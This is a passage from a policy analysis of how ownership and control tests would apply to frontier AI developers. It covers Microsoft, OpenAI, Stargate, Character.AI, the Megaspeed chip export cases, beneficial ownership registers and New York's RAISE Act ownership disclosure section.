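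Multiplying the stakes gives A's share of C's profits, while passing control down the chain reflects who can give orders, because A chooses B's directors and they vote all of B's shares in C, not 60% of them. With five 50% links in a row, the company at the top would be entitled to about 3% of the profits at the bottom, but the bottom company would still be restricted.

Davis Polk also gives an example in which the rule does not apply. A owns 49% of B, B owns 60% of C, and A owns the other 40% of C directly.

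| Structure | Multiplying the percentages | Passing control down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of B; B owns 50% of C | 30%, not restricted | Restricted |
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 50% of C | 25%, not restricted | Restricted |
| A owns 49% of B; B owns 60% of C; A owns 40% of C | 69.4%, restricted | Not restricted |

In the last row, A is entitled to more than two-thirds of C's profits, but the Treasury counts only A's direct 40% and ignores B's shares because B is not restricted. Davis Polk expects BIS to do the same. A company could stay outside the rule by holding no more than 49%.

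### Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation

Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI's commercial company and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26%, but only the Foundation appoints the board, according to Pritchard (2026) in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* Amazon owns roughly 5% after investing $50 billion, as Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reports.

Under a 50% ownership threshold, nobody controls OpenAI, while under a 25% threshold both Microsoft and the Foundation do, if Microsoft's shares carry ordinary votes. Only a test based on the power to choose directors identifies the Foundation as the sole controller.

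Microsoft's influence over OpenAI also comes from contracts, which the two companies loosened in April 2026. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Microsoft remains the main cloud supplier, and OpenAI's products normally appear first on its Azure service, though OpenAI can now sell them through any cloud company. Microsoft has been receiving 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and the new terms cap the total payments, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*. The payments run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*.

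Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*. In the following quarter Microsoft earned $10 billion from them, about 11% of its total revenue, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

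If Microsoft cut its stake to 24%, it would fall below the 25% line. It would probably still count as a controller under a test like the Federal Reserve's, because payments of 20% of revenue are far above the 2% limit for a stake of that size. The April changes, by contrast, weakened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI without any shares changing hands, so they would not have changed the result of a percentage test.

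Britain's competition authority began examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in December 2023. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI's policy since 2019 but did not control it.

If a law made OpenAI's controller pay for an accident, the Foundation would be the obvious candidate, but it might have little to pay with. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), and a catastrophe that ruined OpenAI would wipe out most of that sum. Microsoft could pay, but it doesn't choose OpenAI's directors. In the invented group, P has the money and controls the board, but in real groups those may belong to different organizations.

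Microsoft's licence lets it offer OpenAI's models to its own customers. If responsibility falls on whoever controls a model, Microsoft could answer for those copies regardless of its stake in OpenAI.

### Ventures with two parents

In a 50/50 venture, each parent can block a decision but neither can force one through, so each can truthfully tell a regulator that it has no power to direct the venture. Neither parent normally includes the venture's revenue in its consolidated accounts, so a law that relied on those accounts would leave V's revenue out of both P's total and the investor's.

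EU competition law can hold both parents of a joint venture liable for its conduct if they exercised decisive influence over it together. The American chemical companies DuPont and Dow each owned half of a venture that took part in a cartel in chloroprene, a synthetic rubber. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the decision to hold both liable on that basis. The Commission can presume decisive influence when one parent owns the whole company, but with a 50% stake it has to show how the parents actually ran the business.

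The stakes need not be equal. Panasonic owned 64.5% of a television-tube venture and Toshiba owned 35.5%. In 2017 the Court upheld Toshiba's liability for the venture's part in another cartel, relying on Toshiba's power to veto the business plan. Under EU law, a veto can be enough if it covers strategic decisions and goes beyond the protections any minority investor would want.

Stargate shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell who controls a joint venture. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced a new company that would spend up to $500 billion on American data centers over four years. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. According to press reports at the time, SoftBank and OpenAI had stakes of about 40% each. The partners have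 not published an agreement that would show who can veto which decisions.

On those figures, neither company would count as a parent under a 50% threshold, but both would under a 25% threshold. If each must approve the budget, EU law would probably treat them as joint controllers.

The name "Stargate" also covers more than the company. OpenAI has used it for data centers that other firms own, including the first, in Abilene, Texas. Oracle rents the buildings there from a venture of developers and investment funds and supplies the computing power to OpenAI. A law that placed duties on "Stargate" would have to specify a legal entity for each site.

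Who controls V depends on its shareholders' agreement. If the investor only collects its share of the rent while P picks the chips and hires C, P alone controls V. If V needs approval from both to buy chips or sign leases, both control it. A legislature could then count V's revenue and computing power in both groups. This double counting does little harm if the totals are used only to decide whether a company is large.

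### Influence without shares

In August 2024 Google got much of what a buyer would want from Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters, without buying the company. It licensed the start-up's technology non-exclusively for a reported $2.7 billion and hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both former Google employees, along with about 30 of roughly 130 staff. Character.AI remained a separate company and said it would rely more on other firms' models.

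A test based on percentage of ownership would not cover a licensing deal like the one between Google and Character.AI. Character.AI trained the old models and so would remain their developer, even though the people who understood them best had left. Google could retrain the technology it had licensed but had no say over the chatbots Character.AI still offered the public.

A lawsuit came close to testing Google's responsibility. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. The licensing deal came six months after his death, so the case against Google rested largely on its earlier relationship with the start-up. Garcia alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google, and that Google had supplied the start-up with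 computing power while knowing the risks. Google replied that the companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims, including those against Google. She held that Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google was liable as the maker of a component of the product, and that it had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. At this stage she had to assume the allegations were true and decide only whether they could succeed. Neither theory required Google to control Character.AI, because a component maker is liable for its part in the product and an abettor is liable for knowingly giving substantial help.

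In January 2026 Garcia, Character.AI and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, along with families who had sued in other states, so the court took the question no further. They did not disclose the terms.

Competition authorities have dealt with such deals more directly. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its models. Britain's competition authority concluded that the team and the licence together amounted to a business, so the deal was in effect a merger, which it then cleared. By the same reasoning, an AI law could require a company that licenses a developer's model and hires the people who trained it to take over the duties for that model, at least for the copies it runs.

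### Bright lines or judgment on the facts

The table applies the main tests to these arrangements. It assumes that each stake carries ordinary votes.

| Holder and company | 5% | 25% | 50% or more | Appoints most directors | Judged on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, 26% of OpenAI | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Control |
| Microsoft, 27% of OpenAI | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Influence without control, in Britain's view |
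| Amazon, roughly 5% of OpenAI | Borderline | Missed | Missed | Missed | Probably no control |
| SoftBank and OpenAI, reportedly 40% each of Stargate | Both caught | Both caught | Missed | Not public | Possibly joint control |
| P, 50% of V | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Depends on the vetoes |
| Google, licence and hires from Character.AI | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Arguable |

A fixed ownership percentage makes a rule predictable. An exporter with a thousand customers can apply the rule without consulting a lawyer about each one, and an investor knows before signing whether it will cover the deal. This predictability matters most where people are liable for honest mistakes, as they are under the Affiliates Rule.

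If the law sets a 50% ownership threshold for control, companies know exactly where to stop. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive. The shares reportedly carried no votes. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the commentator Siegler (2026) infers that large technology companies stay short of controlling stakes in AI laboratories only because control would raise red flags, but founders who want to stay independent also have reason to refuse a majority owner. Whatever the motive, a law with only a 50% threshold would not cover such stakes.

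The Treasury has not always relied on its ownership threshold alone. In 2019 it lifted sanctions on the Russian energy group En+ after the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake from about 70% to just under 45%. It also required that he vote no more than 35% of the shares. That voting limit would have been unnecessary if owning less than half had been enough to end his control.

Judging each case on its facts avoids these problems but takes time. The British inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI lasted 15 months, and by the end OpenAI relied less on Microsoft for computing power than it had at the start. A laboratory can release several generations of models in that time. Like veil piercing, case-by-case judgment also leaves investors unsure in advance whether they will be held responsible.

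The Federal Reserve's presumptions are a good compromise for AI, because there are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to study each one. A law could presume that a company controls a developer if it holds at least 25% of the votes, can appoint most of the board, or has a licence from the developer and has hired its team. The company would have to comply until it proved that it did not have control. The regulator would also need the power to designate a controller that meets none of these tests, as the Commerce Department's committee can list a company below the 50% ownership threshold.

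The right ownership cutoff also depends on the consequences of meeting it. If the only consequence is that a group's revenue or computing power counts towards a threshold, a company wrongly included by a low cutoff just has some extra paperwork. But if the owner has to pay for a catastrophe, a mistake could ruin an investor who had no say, so a court should look at who actually made the decisions.

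All of these tests depend on the regulator knowing who holds the shares and what the contracts contain. Exporters cannot comply with the Affiliates Rule without tracing a foreign customer's ownership to its ultimate beneficial owners, according to JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025).

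## Can regulators find out who the owner is? The evidence from AI chip sales

Export control is the only field of AI policy in which companies have had to apply ownership tests for years. Since November 2023, whether an exporter of advanced chips needs a licence has depended partly on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so sellers have to trace the buyer's ownership up to that parent.

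The seller itself checks who owns the buyer. Officials review licence applications, but a seller that finds no Chinese parent has no reason to apply, so officials may never hear of the sale. A buyer whose ownership records stop before reaching its ultimate parent can therefore get chips without a licence from a careless seller, and sometimes even from a careful one.

The test also works badly when the ultimate owner is a person. A businessman who lives in Shanghai and owns a Singapore company outright has no headquarters in China, so on a literal reading his company has no Chinese parent.

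### Who owns Megaspeed?

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rents out Nvidia's AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation in 2023 and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. But AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), which draws on business filings, dates the legal entity to 2015, when it was called 7Road International. It took its present name in March 2023.

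Swiftdata, another Singapore company, formed in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed. The filings list the same director and company secretary for both companies. The headquarters test depends on who owns Swiftdata, but AsiaOne does not name the owner.

Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, followed corporate records further and found a network of companies linking Megaspeed to "historical Chinese state investment". Past state investment is a good reason to investigate a buyer, but the licence rule depends on the current parent, and this link does not prove that a Chinese company controls Megaspeed now.

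Even a complete list of Megaspeed's shareholders might not explain where its money came from. The company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but it spent only about $845,000 in cash on investment that year. Most of the growth probably came through credit, leases or advance payments, and the people who provide those are not shareholders.

A list of directors can also miss the person in charge. According to press reports, Alice Huang stopped being managing director in November 2023. But American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August.

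### The investigations and the denials

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Justice and Commerce (Department of Justice, 2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

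The reason for that handover is disputed. According to 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026), the New York Times reported that Commerce stopped its own inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and told them a senior Commerce official had agreed to it. Commerce officials replied that the senior official had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case.

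Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it does prosecute fraud. A Singapore buyer that lied to its supplier could therefore face charges at home, but one that openly rented chips to Chinese customers probably could not.

The joint statement gives no result for the June inspection. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which Megaspeed said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. Nvidia has said the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked". An inspector can confirm that chips are still in their racks, which is evidence against smuggling,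 but this does not show who owns Swiftdata and shows little about who is using the chips from abroad.

American officials suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips, a powerful Nvidia line, in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The link alone does not prove that the chips came through Megaspeed. Scripps News' *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies breaking any law, has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry, and has pledged to cooperate with the American authorities.

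On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List for all items covered by American export rules, and officials will presume denial of any licence application. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion and does not state that any took place. It found no report of criminal charges. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and several others had wanted the listing for months, but the decision belonged to Commerce, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026).

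Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, BIS had to name each company individually. It listed Swiftdata, four companies in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which press reports describe as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. If Swiftdata owns another company that BIS doesn't know about, the listing does not cover it.

### Did Megaspeed break a rule?

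The answer depends on facts that no court or agency has established in public. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Nvidia's advanced chips needed a licence from the start, wherever they went. If the parent is elsewhere but someone moved the chips to China, moving them without a licence was illegal.

But if the parent is elsewhere and the chips stayed in Malaysia while Chinese companies rented them over the internet, Megaspeed might have given those companies what the chip rules were meant to deny them without breaking the rules. BIS's published position put such rentals outside the export rules until November 2026. An honest register and a thorough inspection would not have prevented this.

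### Two buyers in California

On November 25, 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that both companies had Chinese owners. The reporters used corporate filings and court records, according to Faisal's summary in *CBS Investigation* (2026). The American government has not accused either company of wrongdoing (AIAIAI.FYI, *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips*, 2026).

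RiCloud AI, a data center firm in San Jose, became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated. It later became a "preferred" partner, which gives it priority access to chips. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is headquartered in Shenzhen and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings.

That classification explains why the headquarters test probably did not apply. The export rules cover chips that leave the United States or change hands in a foreign country, and a sale between two California companies does neither. If RiCloud shipped its own servers to a data center abroad, the test probably would apply, because the company holding the chips there would have a parent in Shenzhen.

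When chips are rented, the customer's ownership matters too. This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky, for $120 million. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the deal covers about 2,400 chips, more than three times the remote access rule's threshold. The rule would matter only if the customer or its ultimate parent were in China or another listed country, or if the customer were passing the computing power on to someone who was. If neither is true, a lease like this is legal, but whoever approves it should find out who the final users are.

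The other company, Aivres, has Nvidia's highest partner rank. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, but changed its name after the United States put the parent on the Entity List in March 2023 (Haslam 2026, *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*).

Aivres itself is not on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the list's restrictions apply when a listed company is "a party to the transaction", and a parent that takes no part in a sale is not normally a party. The Affiliates Rule would probably not have applied to Aivres even if it had been in force, because it covers foreign companies and Aivres is American.

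Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of goods to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips, according to trade records analysed by the New York Times. The headquarters test applies to the company that receives the chips, but here the company with the Chinese parent was the sender, Aivres. Exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia needed no licence in that period unless the recipient had a parent in China or another restricted country, so Aivres may have complied with every rule.

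The November 2026 licence requirement for those four countries closes part of this gap, because Aivres does not seem to qualify for the exemption for groups with an American parent.

### What failed in each case

| Company | What outsiders could learn about its owner | Why ownership did not stop the sales |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Its direct parent and some past Chinese state investment | Nobody has publicly established its ultimate parent, and renting to Chinese users was not an export |
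| RiCloud AI | Its parent and the parent's headquarters | The sales took place inside the United States |
| Aivres | Its parent, whose name it once shared | The Entity List named the parent but not the subsidiary |

Only Megaspeed's owners were hard to identify. Yuxing is a listed company with a published address, and anyone who had dealt with Aivres under its old name knew where it came from. Nvidia could have learned about both parents quickly. It may well have known and concluded, perhaps correctly, that the law allowed the sales. Better ownership records would not have changed the outcome in California. Congress or BIS would have to decide whether a Chinese-owned company in San Jose should be able to buy these chips, since such a company can give its parent remote access to them without shipping anything.

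Nvidia approved Megaspeed in four days, and Commerce took about two years from opening its inquiry to listing the company. Neither had to publish what it knew about the owner. The case supports a rule requiring buyers to prove who owns them before the first shipment, which would put the burden on the party that has the documents. An honest buyer could do that in days, though a dishonest one could still invent an owner.

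### What Nvidia changed

In July 2026, Nvidia had already cut its list of approved Asian customers by more than half and vetted buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan more strictly, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). After the new licence rule took effect in November, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026).

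On November 30 Nvidia announced a broader programme. New cloud providers outside the United States will have to use a security tool, and Nvidia will inspect sites after shipping the chips (AiSeek, *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan*, 2026). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, launched in 2025, already runs on more than 100,000 data center chips. The company is also appointing a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a head of national security intelligence, who will all report to the chief executive (Morales, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, 2026). Nvidia says a new board committee will oversee export compliance.

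Site visits and monitoring software should make it harder to move chips secretly to Shanghai, but they do much less to establish who owns the companies buying them. The tool requirement would not have covered RiCloud or Aivres, which are American, or existing customers such as Megaspeed. Nvidia's departments also do not always seem to act on the same information. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's public directory still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner in late November 2026, 17 months after the company had gone on the "no sell" list.

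### How far this applies to AI developers

An AI safety regulator is in a much better position than a chip exporter, because it already knows who the few frontier developers are. If D must publish a safety framework, the state can check whether D has done so without knowing who owns P.

Ownership matters once the law uses it for more than a list, such as to add up a group's revenue or make a parent pay. The chip cases are a warning because these uses change owners' incentives. An investor in D has little reason to hide while being listed has no consequences. If controlling D made an investor liable for D's accidents, an investor close to the threshold for control would have the same reason as a restricted chip buyer to hold shares through a company in another country.

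The companies around the developer are harder to see. In the invented group, P's half of V is easy to find in P's records, but the outside investor may be a fund whose own investors are secret. V's lenders might be able to seize the chips that D depends on, but they own no part of D, so they would not appear in the ownership statement that New York requires. Megaspeed's growth in 2024 shows how much money can enter an AI business by a route that a shareholder list does not cover.

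S is also a risk because D knows that S distributes its models abroad but may not know who owns S's largest customer. If a hostile government controls that customer, D's misuse monitoring could target the wrong kind of threat.

The chip cases also weaken the case for having cloud companies check their customers on the government's behalf. A cloud company would earn money from every customer it accepted, as Nvidia did from Megaspeed, RiCloud and Aivres. A duty to check would achieve little unless someone else also examined the evidence and the company faced a penalty for accepting a customer whose owner it could not identify.

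## Extending beneficial ownership rules to AI developers

Most rich countries already require ordinary companies to disclose their real owners, mainly to catch money launderers. New York has extended the idea to AI developers in one section of the RAISE Act, about a page long. Older ownership laws are much longer because legislators had to deal with evasive owners, false filings and privacy lawsuits, which New York has not yet faced.

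### How ownership registers work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering. In Recommendation 24, it asks governments to ensure that officials can quickly find out who ultimately owns or controls any company. Since 2022, it has also told them to keep this information in a register or an equally effective system. The beneficial owner must be a human being, so a company that names only another company as its owner has not identified its beneficial owner.

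Countries usually identify a company's beneficial owner in stages. They start with anyone whose stake meets a set threshold, which FATF caps at 25%. Then they look for anyone who controls the company in another way, such as through a right to appoint its directors. If both searches fail, the company names its most senior manager. A company with thousands of small shareholders may therefore list a chief executive who owns almost none of it.

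The company files the report, so it has to question its own shareholders. British law lets a company freeze the shares of an investor who refuses to answer. Checking these reports has been the weakest part of the system. Britain opened a public register in 2016 but did not require owners to prove their identity until November 2025. The EU also relies on banks, which must report any mismatch between the register and what a customer has told them.

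Public access has caused the most trouble. In 2018 the EU required its member states to open their registers to everyone. Sovim, a Luxembourg real estate company, and a businessman known as WM challenged the rule, and WM argued that publication would expose his family to kidnapping and blackmail. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court of Justice struck down the rule because letting anyone look up a person's holdings seriously interfered with private life and was not strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands took their registers offline almost at once. The Court accepted that journalists and campaign groups can have a legitimate interest in the information, and a 2024 directive gives them access on that basis.

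### The American register

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, created a register of companies' beneficial owners at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it. Under FinCEN's rules, senior officers have substantial control, as does anyone who can appoint most of the board or substantially influences important decisions. Law enforcement can use the filings, but the public cannot see them.

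The Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, as GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) explains. Most already report to another regulator. The exemptions covered listed companies, banks and advisers to venture capital funds. They also covered any firm with an American office, more than 20 full-time employees and over $5 million in yearly receipts, because FinCEN considered such firms less likely to launder money. In the invented group, D would have been exempt because of its size alone, while V, which has no staff, might have had to report.

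In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners, to reduce the burden on business. The 2022 rule had covered about 32.6 million companies, while FinCEN expected about 20,000 to report in the first year under the new rule.

The exemption depends on where the company was formed, not on where its owners live. GAO notes that a foreigner can generally form an American company in the same way as a resident. A foreign investor can therefore stay off the register by buying into an AI business through a company formed in Delaware.

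Other records fill only part of the gap. Most states ask corporations to name their officers or directors, but not their shareholders. Thirty states require the names and addresses of the members or managers of a limited liability company (LLC), a common form for small firms and shell companies, but a manager need not own any of the company. The Treasury's 2026 risk assessment described criminals using shell companies to launder money from drugs, hacking and fraud. GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to deal with the risks that the new exemptions create, but the Treasury disagreed.

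New York's ownership law for LLCs takes its definitions from the federal act, so it narrowed at the same time and now covers only LLCs formed outside the United States. On December 19, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have changed this, saying that New York businesses should not face heavier burdens than federal law imposes, according to Mondaq's *New York LLC Transparency Act Reporting Limited to Non US LLCs*. She signed the RAISE Act the same day, the law firm Alston & Bird reports. New York will therefore require a large AI developer to disclose its owners, but not an American LLC that owns the developer's chips.

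### Accuracy and effect

Registers contain many errors when nobody checks the filings. The campaign group Global Witness examined the British register in 2018 and found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Thousands of companies had named a foreign company where the law required a person.

Professional intermediaries do not reliably check their clients' identities either. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and wrote to more than 3,700 firms, in 182 countries, that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in the United States and Britain.

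The evidence on whether disclosure changes behaviour is mixed. In 2017 Britain extended its register to Scottish limited partnerships, a form that money launderers had often used. By the end of that year new registrations were about 80% below their peak, according to Global Witness. Press exposure may have caused part of the fall, and some owners probably moved to other kinds of company.

American housing provides a closer test, since in 2016 the Treasury began requiring title insurers to report the people behind companies that bought expensive homes for cash in certain places. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala found that these purchases then fell by about 70%. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi later found no consistent effect and suggested that the Treasury had done too little to check the reports and enforce the rule.

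Ownership filings from frontier AI developers would be easier to verify. FinCEN could never have examined 32 million filings, but New York will receive perhaps a dozen, and one official could check each against the company's share register.

### Section 1428, clause by clause

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate publishes, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

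| Clause | What it requires of a large frontier developer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File a statement and pay a share of the office's costs before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | Whether the state can halt a model or only impose penalties |
| 2 | Use the office's form, and renew it every two years, when ownership of the model changes hands, or when the information changes materially | Whether an exclusive licence to the weights counts |
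| 3(a) and (b) | Give its identity, every name it trades under, its main address and its New York offices | Its subsidiaries and sister companies |
| 3(c), private companies | List everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, and former 5% owners from the past five years | What "interest" and "beneficially own" mean |
| 3(c), public companies | List everyone who beneficially owns 50% or more | Which rule applies to a private subsidiary of a public parent |
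| 3(d) | Name three contacts for official questions | Nothing important |
| 4 | Pay a "pro rata" share of the cost of running the scheme | Whether shares depend on revenue or something else |
| 5 | Pay $1,000 for each day without a filing or with false information uncorrected | Whether a larger penalty also applies |
| 6 | Appear on a public list of filers | How much of each statement the list will include |

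The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. A company that wanted to hide an owner could easily afford it. But the attorney general's much larger fines apply when a large developer fails to "transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires. An ownership statement is arguably such a document, and section 1428 provides that its penalties add to any others. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a developer that kept operating without a statement, because an older New York statute allows such orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

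The section allows "persons or entities" to be listed, whereas FATF's standard requires a human being. D could therefore list an investment fund that owns 8% without identifying who is behind the fund, unless "beneficially own" requires D to do so. Megaspeed's filings similarly name a direct owner, Swiftdata, but leave the ultimate owner unclear.

The sentence on former owners is carelessly worded. It covers people who held 5% of "such owner or its predecessors", but the section never defines "such owner". The phrase probably means the developer, but it could also mean any current 5% owner, in which case D would have to list people who used to own part of its investors.

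The private and public rules also overlap. Read literally, they require Google to file both lists, the 5% list because Google is privately held and the 50% list because its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded. The legislature probably meant to apply the lighter rule to groups with a listed parent, since listed companies already disclose their largest shareholders to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

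The Act does not make clear who may read the ownership statements. The public list must leave out the three contacts' details. That exception would be unnecessary if the list contained only company names, so the legislature may have expected the office to publish more. Another section exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from New York's freedom of information law, but does not mention ownership statements. A journalist could therefore request one, and the developer would have to rely on the general exceptions for trade secrets and personal privacy.

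### Registration so far

DIGIT, the office that runs the scheme, got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened the registration portal on November 10. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson would not give details of what would happen to companies that fail to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and was still hiring its staff, according to EconoTimes.

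By early December the office had apparently not published any names, and companies still had until January 1 to file. For now, outsiders can only guess which companies count as large frontier developers. The list will show which companies have accepted that label by filing, and if a well-known laboratory is missing, reporters and officials can ask why.

### Shares or votes?

The ownership thresholds apply to an "interest" in the developer, but the Act does not specify whether that means a share of the company's value or of its votes. The two are often similar in ordinary companies but differ widely in several companies that build frontier models.

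Meta has one class of shares with one vote each and another with ten. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, owns about 13% of the company and casts about 61% of the votes. Because Meta is publicly traded, it lists only owners with an interest of 50% or more. That list names only Zuckerberg if "interest" means votes, and is empty if it means shares.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes with about an eighth of the shares. Each holds only about a quarter of the votes, so even a test based on votes would miss them unless the office counted them as one owner. The Act's phrase about people "acting in concert" might allow that, but founders who usually vote the same way may not have agreed to.

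Anthropic is harder to classify, and its classification is about to change. On October 26, 2026, the company filed to sell shares to the public. According to the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the sale can't begin until the filing takes effect, so Anthropic may still be private when section 1428 comes into force. If so, it must list its 5% owners.

Google's stake of roughly 14% would then appear if "interest" means shares, but might not if it means votes, because Google's shares reportedly carried no votes in 2025.

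*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong, describes who controlled Anthropic before its listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, holds a single "class T" share that lets it elect four of the seven directors, although one of those four seats was vacant in October. The company's certificate of incorporation prevents other shareholders from overriding the trust. The trust agreement is not public, and the trustees choose their own successors.

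Anthropic's listing would add a second centre of control. Only one of the five classes of common stock is for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders would have one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters other than electing the trust's directors. The founders would lose this majority if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days. Public investors would gain no ordinary control over Anthropic's direction, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

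The table applies the 50% rule to these public companies, and to Anthropic as it would be after the listing.

| Holder | If "interest" means shares | If it means votes | If it includes the power to choose most directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet | Not listed | Listed only if counted together | Listed only if counted together |
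| The founders' company, Anthropic | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

Going public could therefore shorten Anthropic's list. Google would drop off it, and so would the former owners, whom only private companies have to name. But the 5% rule would still apply if the founders' majority of votes makes their privately held holding company Anthropic's "ultimate parent", another term that the Act leaves undefined.

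An "interest" in a company ordinarily means a stake in it, which favours counting shares. But the section's purpose favours counting votes, since a regulator mostly wants to know who controls the company. FinCEN's rules for corporations resolve this by using a person's share of the votes or of the company's value, whichever is greater. New York's office could copy that rule, because section 1428 lets it decide what information the form must contain. The office would then learn about both Zuckerberg and Google, but still not about Anthropic's trust.

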